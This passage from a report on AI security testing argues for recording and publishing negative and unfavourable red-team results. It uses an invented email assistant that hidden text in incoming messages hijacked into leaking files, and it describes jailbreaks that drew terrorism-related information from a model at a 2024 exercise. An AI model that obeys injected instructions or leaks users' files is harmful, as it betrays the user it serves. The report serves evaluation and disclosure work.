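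AMTSO comes closest to what a security record should include. Its outcome list and Kaur's counts would together cover most of it. The main additions are separate entries for invalid tests and untested areas.

### A record for the email assistant

A short record of an invented assessment could begin with the facts that apply to every test:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Email assistant 3.2, with the model version of 14 October |
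| Assessor | Outside firm; the vendor paid for the work |
| Dates | 2–13 November |
| Question | Can a stranger get a file out of a user's mailbox? |
| Success rule | The mail server's log shows a file going to an address that the user did not choose |
| Access | Prompts, outputs and mail logs; no access to the model's internals |
| Baseline | Before and after each session, the assistant had to read a harmless item of the same type and send a file at the user's request |
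| Scoring | A script checked the mail log; the assessor also read 30 randomly chosen failed runs from the synthetic suite and found all of them valid |
| Evidence | Messages, settings and full logs kept for two years; only the vendor's security team can open the attack texts |

The results follow, with one row for each test or gap:

| Test | Outcome | What stopped the failed attempts | What the result supports |
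|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message, approval requests off | Succeeded in 6 of 20 runs; no leaks in 20 runs without the hidden text | The model did not act in 14 runs | The leak can happen in this customer's configuration, at a rate of about 12% to 54% for this message |
| Synthetic suite: 30 hostile messages, ten runs each, approval requests off | Succeeded in 3 of 300 runs, all with the same message | A filter blocked the file in 17 runs; the model did not act in 280 | One of the invented messages works; the 1% rate applies only to this suite |
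| Twelve separate expert campaigns, approval requests on | All 12 failed; in the positive control, 5 of 8 campaigns got a file out of an older release with a known flaw | The simulated user declined in 4 campaigns; the model never tried to send a file in 8 | Campaigns of this kind succeed less than about 22% of the time, with 95% confidence |
| Hidden text in PDF attachments, 40 runs | Invalid: the PDF reader had crashed, and the baseline check after the session failed | Not applicable | Nothing; the assessor will rerun the test on 16 November |
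| Calendar invitations | Not run: another company operates the calendar, and the vendor excluded it | Not applicable | Nothing; the product manager must decide before release whether to test it |

No test was inconclusive, and the record should state that too, because a reader can't otherwise tell an empty category from a forgotten one.

The column on what stopped each attack matters most to the vendor. In the synthetic suite, the model tried to send a file in 20 of 300 runs, and the filter caught 17 of them. If the vendor relaxed the filter, the leak rate on the same suite could rise from 1% to nearly 7%. In a third of the expert campaigns, only the simulated user's refusal kept the file in the mailbox, so the twelve failures are weak evidence of safety for a customer who has switched off approval requests.

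Separate rows in the record also make readers less likely to combine results that don't belong together. Adding the first two rows would give nine leaks in 320 runs, or 2.8%, which describes neither the customer's message nor the suite. The unit also matters within the suite, where one run in 100 leaked a file but all the leaks came from one of the 30 messages. That message leaked a file in three of its ten runs, about as often as the customer's, and the developer should check whether both exploit the same flaw.

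If the record omitted the entry for the invalid test, someone could describe the 40 PDF runs as 40 failed attacks. The overall numbers would barely change, but readers would wrongly believe that the assessor had tested attachments.

### Objections to keeping such a record

The most practical objection to Kaur's template is the work it requires. A developer who used it for three models and ten categories of harm would have to fill in 660 entries. Kaur replies that laboratories already hold the data when they run the test. That is true of the counts but less true of the rate at which an attack procedure succeeds against an acceptable system, which she describes as hard to estimate. Reuel and colleagues observe that forms and checklists duplicate work and that few evaluators have adopted them in the past. In their survey of published benchmark results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting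 needed to reproduce them.

A test script that records three leaks can also record the other 297 runs with almost no extra work. Separating failed attacks from invalid tests takes longer because somebody has to read the transcripts. At five minutes each, reading all 297 would take about 25 hours, while reading a random sample of 30 would take two and a half. If all 30 are valid, the share of invalid runs is probably below 10%. The assessor may not need a new document for this information. *Audit Cards* (2025), which proposes a checklist for describing the context of an evaluation, allows evaluators to add it to reports they already publish.

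The international network does not specify what evaluators with little money should record first. A sensible order for a security assessment would be the version and configuration, then the counts, then the list of gaps, because nobody can reconstruct these later. Confidence intervals can wait, since an assessor who has kept the logs can calculate them at any time.

Recording what wasn't tested creates a legal risk for the vendor, which varies with the country and the vendor's agreement with the customer. If a calendar invitation later causes a contract to leak, the customer could cite the row as evidence that the vendor knew nobody had tested invitations. But deleting the row wouldn't hide what the vendor knew, because the exclusion probably also appears in emails and in the assessor's terms of work. A report of "no vulnerabilities" that omits the exclusion could look worse in court than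 a row that gives the reason for it and names the person responsible.

The Technology Coalition points out that testing can unexpectedly produce illegal images of child abuse, which companies must report to the authorities. It has created a standard form for telling investigators that the material came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim. The law also prevents some tests. Those belong in the record as "not run", with the legal reason, so that nobody mistakes them for tests the system passed.

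A list of gaps could also help an attacker who steals it. ISED addresses this by giving different readers different amounts of detail. Developers may need the vulnerabilities in full, trusted bodies such as governments can receive sensitive material under controls, and the public gets enough to understand the result. A company can do the same internally. For the email assistant, the exact text that made it leak a contract in six of 20 runs needs more protection than the row about the calendar, since any attacker can think of sending an invitation. A gap that outsiders could not guess, such as an untested internal maintenance account, should be protected as closely as the attack text.

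Failed attacks only put an upper limit on how often such attacks are likely to work, but some readers will treat a row with no successful attacks as a guarantee. Putting the limit beside the zero helps, as in "0 of 12, could be as high as 22%". Kaur similarly wants developers to publish the claim that a result supports, not just that nothing harmful happened. Omitting these rows wouldn't help, since readers can misread a missing row just as easily.

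The Technology Coalition raises a different worry, that thorough testers will look worse than careless ones. A rise in the number of harmful outputs may mean that the system has become more dangerous, or that the company has tested more areas or improved its detection. If regulators and the press judge companies by the total, companies have a reason to test less. This argument about incentives is sound, although the coalition represents technology companies, which would prefer that outsiders didn't count their failures.

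A vendor could also excuse any bad result by claiming that better testing explains the rise in leaks. To test that claim, the vendor can keep a fixed set of attacks, private and unchanged, and report its results separately from those of new attacks. Suppose last year's assessment recorded 30 leaks in 300 runs of the fixed set. This year the same set produces 12 leaks in 300 runs, and new attacks produce 25 in 5,000 runs. The total has risen from 30 to 37, but the leak rate on the fixed set has fallen from 10% to 4%. If that rate had risen as well, the vendor could not blame the extra testing.

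## The case for publishing negative results

The email assistant's assessment record will probably stay with the vendor, the assessor and perhaps a few large customers. Everyone else depends on what those people choose to publish. The argument for publishing negative results has four premises:

1. The results that stay unpublished are not a random sample of all results.
2. People base decisions on the published results.
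3. Sound negative results carry information.
4. Publishing them costs less than the mistakes they prevent.

Selective publication is easy to demonstrate and well documented in other sciences, but nobody seems to have measured the benefits and drawbacks of publishing in AI security. Successful attacks can go unpublished as easily as failed ones, so most of the argument for publishing negative results also applies to unfavourable results.

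### How selection distorts the record in both directions

Suppose an attack that hijacks email assistants works 10% of the time, and many research teams each try it 50 times. The average team gets five successes and may decide that this is too few for a paper. If only teams with eight or more successes publish, about one team in eight will publish, and the published success rate will average about 17.6%. The published results will then overstate the attack's success rate by about three quarters, even though each team reported its own results accurately.

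Vendors have an incentive to publish only the tests that find no problems. Suppose an AI assistant leaks a file in response to 1% of hostile messages, and the vendor runs ten separate tests of 100 messages each. Each test has a 37% chance of producing no leaks, so there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten produces none. The vendor can publish that test and withhold the other nine.

A clean test is almost worthless as evidence if the vendor picked it from many. Suppose a buyer thinks an assistant's leak rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5% of messages. If the vendor ran only one test of 100 messages and found no leaks, she should lower her probability that the rate is 1% from 50% to about 38%. If the vendor ran ten such tests and showed her only a clean one, her probability should stay at almost 50%, because ten tests would nearly always include a clean one at either leak rate.

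The usual upper bound on the leak rate, about 3% after 100 clean messages, also fails. A product that leaks on 3% of messages has a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests, rather than the 5% the bound assumes.

These biases don't cancel out. A buyer who finds a published attack success rate of 17.6% and a vendor's report of no leaks can't average them to get the true rate. She needs to know how many tests each side ran, which selective publication leaves out.

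### Evidence from other sciences

There is no general register of AI security tests, so nobody can count the ones that go unpublished. Other fields have found ways to estimate their unpublished results.

Some psychology journals offer Registered Reports, in which reviewers judge the question and the method before the results exist. Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared these with ordinary psychology papers. The hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports, according to *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results*, a 2026 article from TAIRC, a group that works on AI evaluation and disclosure. Scheel and colleagues did not take the gap as proof that the ordinary papers were wrong. Some of it may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they already doubt. Even so, a gap of 52 percentage points is hard to explain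 without selective publication or selective analysis.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations that describe moving fluids, a job that standard numerical methods already do well. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, such as an unnecessarily slow version of that method. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven.

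McGreivy and Hakim also found a way to detect missing results. Of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage, 61 (80%) reported it in the abstract. They then sampled 60 papers on a technique widely known to be slower than standard methods. Only five (8%) gave the speed comparison in the abstract, and seven (12%) gave it anywhere. Without selective reporting, the two groups should have mentioned speed about equally often. They call this evidence rather than proof, and their review covers one corner of physics, so the 79% does not carry over to AI security. But security tests can have a similar flaw. A vendor that tests its assistant only against old, well-known attacks makes it look good by choosing an easy test.

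Machine-learning researchers have complained for years that negative results go unpublished. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) describes a "chronic allergy to negative results" and mentions a 2017 workshop on negative results in computer vision as a rare exception. It also suggests that authors who hold back such results may be responding to editors' preferences. In computer security, the LASER workshops invited papers on failed experiments.

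*Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to set out the case in full for machine learning. According to TAIRC's article, the paper argues that a research culture that rewards gains in predictive performance gives people a reason to suppress findings that show no improvement, even if those findings would save others from repeating the work. Karl and colleagues do not claim that every failed experiment deserves a paper.

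### Who depends on published results

Kaur observes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before releasing a model, and that regulators have begun to treat these as their main evidence for oversight. A hospital or city council that buys an AI product has even less evidence, because it usually can't demand the developer's internal tests.

Publication matters less to people who can already see the full record. The assistant's product manager doesn't need a publication to learn that twelve attack campaigns failed. A regulator that can demand every test would also gain less than a buyer, although publication would let outsiders check the regulator's conclusions. Publication matters most to buyers, competing developers and independent researchers.

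Sound negative results can help those readers avoid wasted work. Wang (2026) tested a similar idea with AI research agents in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*. One agent turned each failed attempt into a short, structured record in a shared bank. Another agent had to explicitly adopt or reject those records before proposing its next experiment. On two problems in mathematical physics, agents with the bank solved new tasks that every comparison system had failed, and the approach outperformed ordinary research agents while using less text. A bank built on one problem also helped with others.

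The experiment used software agents that read records made for them, so it is only indirect evidence about human assessors. But it suggests that how negative results are reported matters. A vague remark that "several approaches did not work" would have given Wang's agents little to adopt or reject.

Publication also lets readers combine tests that are too small to be useful alone. One test of 520 prompts with no failures is only weak evidence that a product fails on one prompt in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. But nine such tests, from nine teams that chose their prompts independently, would reduce the odds of the higher failure rate about tenfold. This works only if the teams would have published whatever they found. If four more teams had seen failures and not reported them, combining the nine published tests would make readers wrongly confident in the lower rate.

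### The red-teaming report that never appeared

In October 2024, testers attacked four AI products at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, The Decoder's summary of a WIRED investigation, reports that around 40 researchers took part over two days and found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. One target, Meta's Llama model, gave information about joining terrorist groups when prompted in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

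The organisers finished a report, but it was never published. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that it was withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee added that releasing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. In a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant confirms that the report was never published and invites readers to draw their own conclusions from the timing, January 2025. There is therefore good evidence that the report went unpublished, but the political explanation, though plausible, rests on unofficial accounts.

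Kennedy and colleagues almost certainly describe the same exercise. Their 2025 paper covers an event at the same conference, run by the same non-profit, Humane Intelligence, with four model owners and NIST's framework for generative AI risks. It refers only to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". The numbers of testers don't match exactly, since Kennedy and colleagues say they chose the red team from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier exercise. They published the design but not the 139 methods or the number of attempts behind them.

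Most of the missing findings are what this report calls unfavourable results rather than negative ones, because the attacks worked. Company representatives attended, so the four owners could presumably start fixing the flaws, but other developers lost the chance to try the same attacks on their own models. Some participants also found categories in NIST's framework too vague to use, and other organisations kept relying on it without seeing that evidence.

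The US government sometimes publishes such work. In November 2025, NIST published a report on its ARIA pilot, the separate exercise in which those high scorers had taken part. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to the abstract. Among other things, the testers tried to make a television guide reveal plot twists, which stood in for private or dangerous information. NIST's ARIA report (2025) identifies the applications in its example results only by letter. The annotations that it labels calibrated include 49 judgements that an application had broken a rule and 218 that it had not. Later, CAISI joined UK AISI, the security company Gray Swan and several leading laboratories in publishing results from the agent-hijacking contest in which every model fell to at least one attack.

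These publications show that an agency can release unfavourable results. Using harmless stand-ins and anonymising products made the ARIA report easier to publish but less useful to someone choosing between products.

### A null result published with its uncertainty

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused to make viruses. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One could use the internet without AI tools, and the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks that together model the process, using a harmless substitute.

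Four of 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and the ratio of the two completion rates has a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. The result is therefore compatible with AI either helping or hindering novices, though a headline could easily report it as "AI doesn't help novices".

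The trial was too small given how few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the internet group's observed rate of 6.6%, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%. They acknowledge this, but their abstract concludes that the models "did not substantially increase" completion. That conclusion is a little too strong for the main outcome if a rise to 17% would be substantial.

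Selective reporting of these data could have reassured the public, by giving only the 5.2% and 6.6% figures, or alarmed it, by giving only the cell-culture results for people who attended nearly every session. In that group, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without it. The difference was statistically significant, but one that strong would appear by chance in at least one of four independent tasks about 10% of the time.

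Because Hong and colleagues published all of this, readers can see that the main outcome is inconclusive and that other measures suggest some benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

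### A rule for publication and its exceptions

TAIRC's article proposes four conditions for publishing a negative result. The test must address an important claim and use a sound method. Its result must be able to change what a sensible reader believes or does, and publication must not cause a worse harm that nobody has dealt with. If a test has a correctable defect, organisations should fix it and rerun the test. They should publish an important but ambiguous result as inconclusive, and they should not hide a sound result because it weakens a sales pitch or a funding report.

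TAIRC uses "negative" more broadly than this report does, to mean any result that counts against the expected claim. The rule therefore also covers unfavourable results, such as a safety test that reveals unacceptable behaviour. TAIRC presents the rule as a proposal and says it has not yet produced or validated a reporting framework.

The condition about changing a reader's belief could become a loophole. A vendor could withhold nine small tests because none of them alone would change anyone's mind, although together they might. It would be better to ask whether the result would matter alongside other tests of the same claim. The rule also lets the organisation decide whether its own result meets the condition, and TAIRC notes that the pressure to hide a result is often greatest when the result matters most.

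Publishing a working attack before the developer has fixed the flaw could help criminals. TAIRC accepts this and recommends coordinated disclosure, with a documented timetable and a later public account where possible. The vendor of the email assistant could first announce that one of 30 synthetic messages had extracted a file, then release the message's text after fixing the flaw. Many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix, so that release may never happen, and the timetable needs a date for publishing at least a summary.

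This objection is weaker for failed attacks. A list of messages that did not work doesn't show an attacker how to get in, though it may save them some time. That is a reason to keep the exact messages private for a while, but it hardly justifies concealing that twelve campaigns failed.

**Test contamination.** If an assessor publishes her test messages, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, and those models will then do well on the test without being safer. ISED advises evaluators to hold back part of each test set and compare performance on the two parts. Suppose an assessor randomly splits 600 hostile messages in half and publishes one half. If next year's assistant leaks in response to three published messages and 15 unpublished ones, contamination is the likely cause, because chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

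ISED doesn't settle what proportion of messages to withhold, but says it probably has to be large, because developers can use released messages to generate similar ones for training. Other researchers can't check the withheld messages. An assessor can still publish the counts, the types of message and how she made them, so contamination limits how much detail she can publish but doesn't prevent publication.

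Unskilled attackers easily produce failed attacks, so if journals and vendors published every negative result, incompetent tests might outnumber sound ones. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that a convincing negative result often needs stronger controls than a small positive improvement. It proposes judging negative results by the importance of the question, the rigour of the experiments and whether the researchers examined other explanations.

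*A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) tested whether extra components that analyse frequency patterns improved a detector for AI-generated fake images and video. The components brought no detectable gain once both versions used the same training procedure. One version of the detector had at first seemed worse than the alternatives, but that deficit vanished when the researchers changed the whole training procedure. If they had published the first comparison, they would have reported a failure caused by the training.

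Every study should have to include the same controls, whatever its result. For a failed attack, this mainly means a positive control. The weak baselines that McGreivy and Hakim found show that favourable results need just as much scrutiny.

Negative results can falsely reassure readers, who may take "no significant difference" to mean "no difference", as the headline about novices would encourage them to do. Printing the range next to the result helps, as in an assessment record. Keeping the result secret does similar harm, because the public then hears only from people with a reason to reassure or alarm it. The risk of false reassurance is greatest when a developer publishes only its clean tests, and more complete publication would correct that.

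An outside assessor often signs an agreement that lets the developer control publication. TAIRC distinguishes information that an organisation legally cannot disclose from information it has agreed to keep secret for convenience. TAIRC suggests that if a contract blocks the publication of findings that affect public risk, the failure may have happened when the parties signed it.

That is sound advice for an assessor with bargaining power, but a small firm that insists on publication may lose the work to a competitor that doesn't. A reasonable compromise would give the vendor a fixed period to remove attack details, but no veto over the result. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over the design, but an advisory board authorised publication. Two of the funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, had a representative on that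 board. The board approved an ambiguous result, which counts in its favour, but outsiders can't tell how it would have handled an alarming one.

These objections affect the premise about the downsides of publication more than the other premises. For most failed attacks, the downsides of a short public summary should be small compared with the work it could save. For a working attack with no known fix, the downsides may outweigh the benefits for a long time. The claim that publication does less harm than the errors it prevents is therefore too broad, but it seems right for counts, versions and methods described in outline.

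### Registering a test in advance

A test team registers its plan by depositing it, before seeing any results, with a service that dates it and prevents later changes. For the email assistant, the plan would name the version, the type of attacker, the number of runs and the rule for success. Kaur wants developers to register the harms under test, the smallest rate they need to detect, the sampling method and the criteria for release.

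If a vendor has to register each test before running it, but runs ten and publishes one, readers can see nine plans without results and ask what happened. Registration also makes it harder to change the definition of success afterwards.

Registered Reports go further, because the publisher accepts a study's plan before the results exist and guarantees publication if the final paper follows it. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that machine-learning journals and conferences adopt them. Researchers would then have no reason to leave out an attack that succeeded in only five of 50 trials.

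Such reviews take time, and outside evaluators sometimes get only about a week with a new model. Registered Reports are therefore better suited to questions that can be studied more slowly, such as whether synthetic tests predict failures in real use. A dated plan is more practical for a test before release.

Registration also doesn't suit expert attackers well, because they choose each message after reading the last reply. They can't list their attacks in advance, but they can register their budget, their access, the success rule and when they will stop. A vendor that wants to keep its plan secret can publish a hash of it, as Anthropic does with undisclosed bugs. The registry then has to show how many hashes each vendor has deposited, or a vendor could register ten plans and reveal only the one that worked.

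A registered plan can still change. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before the participants began, but registered the statistical analysis separately after the start. After the trial, they lowered the threshold for success on one task. They disclosed the change and made it before they knew which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen it to favour one group. An assessor of the email assistant usually knows which version she is testing and sees every leak as it happens, so the same change would deserve more suspicion if she made it.

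Even with registration, a developer can run private tests first and register only the one it expects to pass. Independent assessors, or a rule requiring registration of every test on a release version, would make this harder. Registration also can't force anyone to publish, but it lets others see when the results of a registered test are missing.

### Different disclosures for different readers

ISED's layered approach, which gives the public, trusted bodies and developers different amounts of detail, offers an alternative to choosing between full publication and secrecy. It starts from a presumption of transparency and asks evaluators to justify what they hold back. Evaluators who can't release dangerous test questions should explain how they created and checked them, perhaps with invented examples. For the email assistant, the layers might look like this:

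| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| Public | Version, dates, number of campaigns and leaks, upper bounds, main gaps, and who paid |
| Trusted bodies | The same, plus the attack texts and the held-back messages, under access controls |
| Vendor | Everything needed for repairs, including full logs, as soon as the assessor confirms a leak |

A buyer could learn from the public layer that all twelve expert campaigns failed, without learning how to write the message that did extract a contract. A trusted body could check that the campaigns were competent.

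The approach depends heavily on who decides what goes in each layer. A vendor could call every unfavourable result sensitive, and the public could not judge the claim. The number of leaks rarely helps an attacker, so an assessor who withholds it should have to explain why.

Trusted bodies can also fail to pass results on to the public. The unpublished exercise of 2024 had a government partner, and the companies under test were present, so the government and the developers may both have received the results while the public got nothing. A default publication date would help. The assessor would release the public summary on that date unless a named official published a written reason for a delay.
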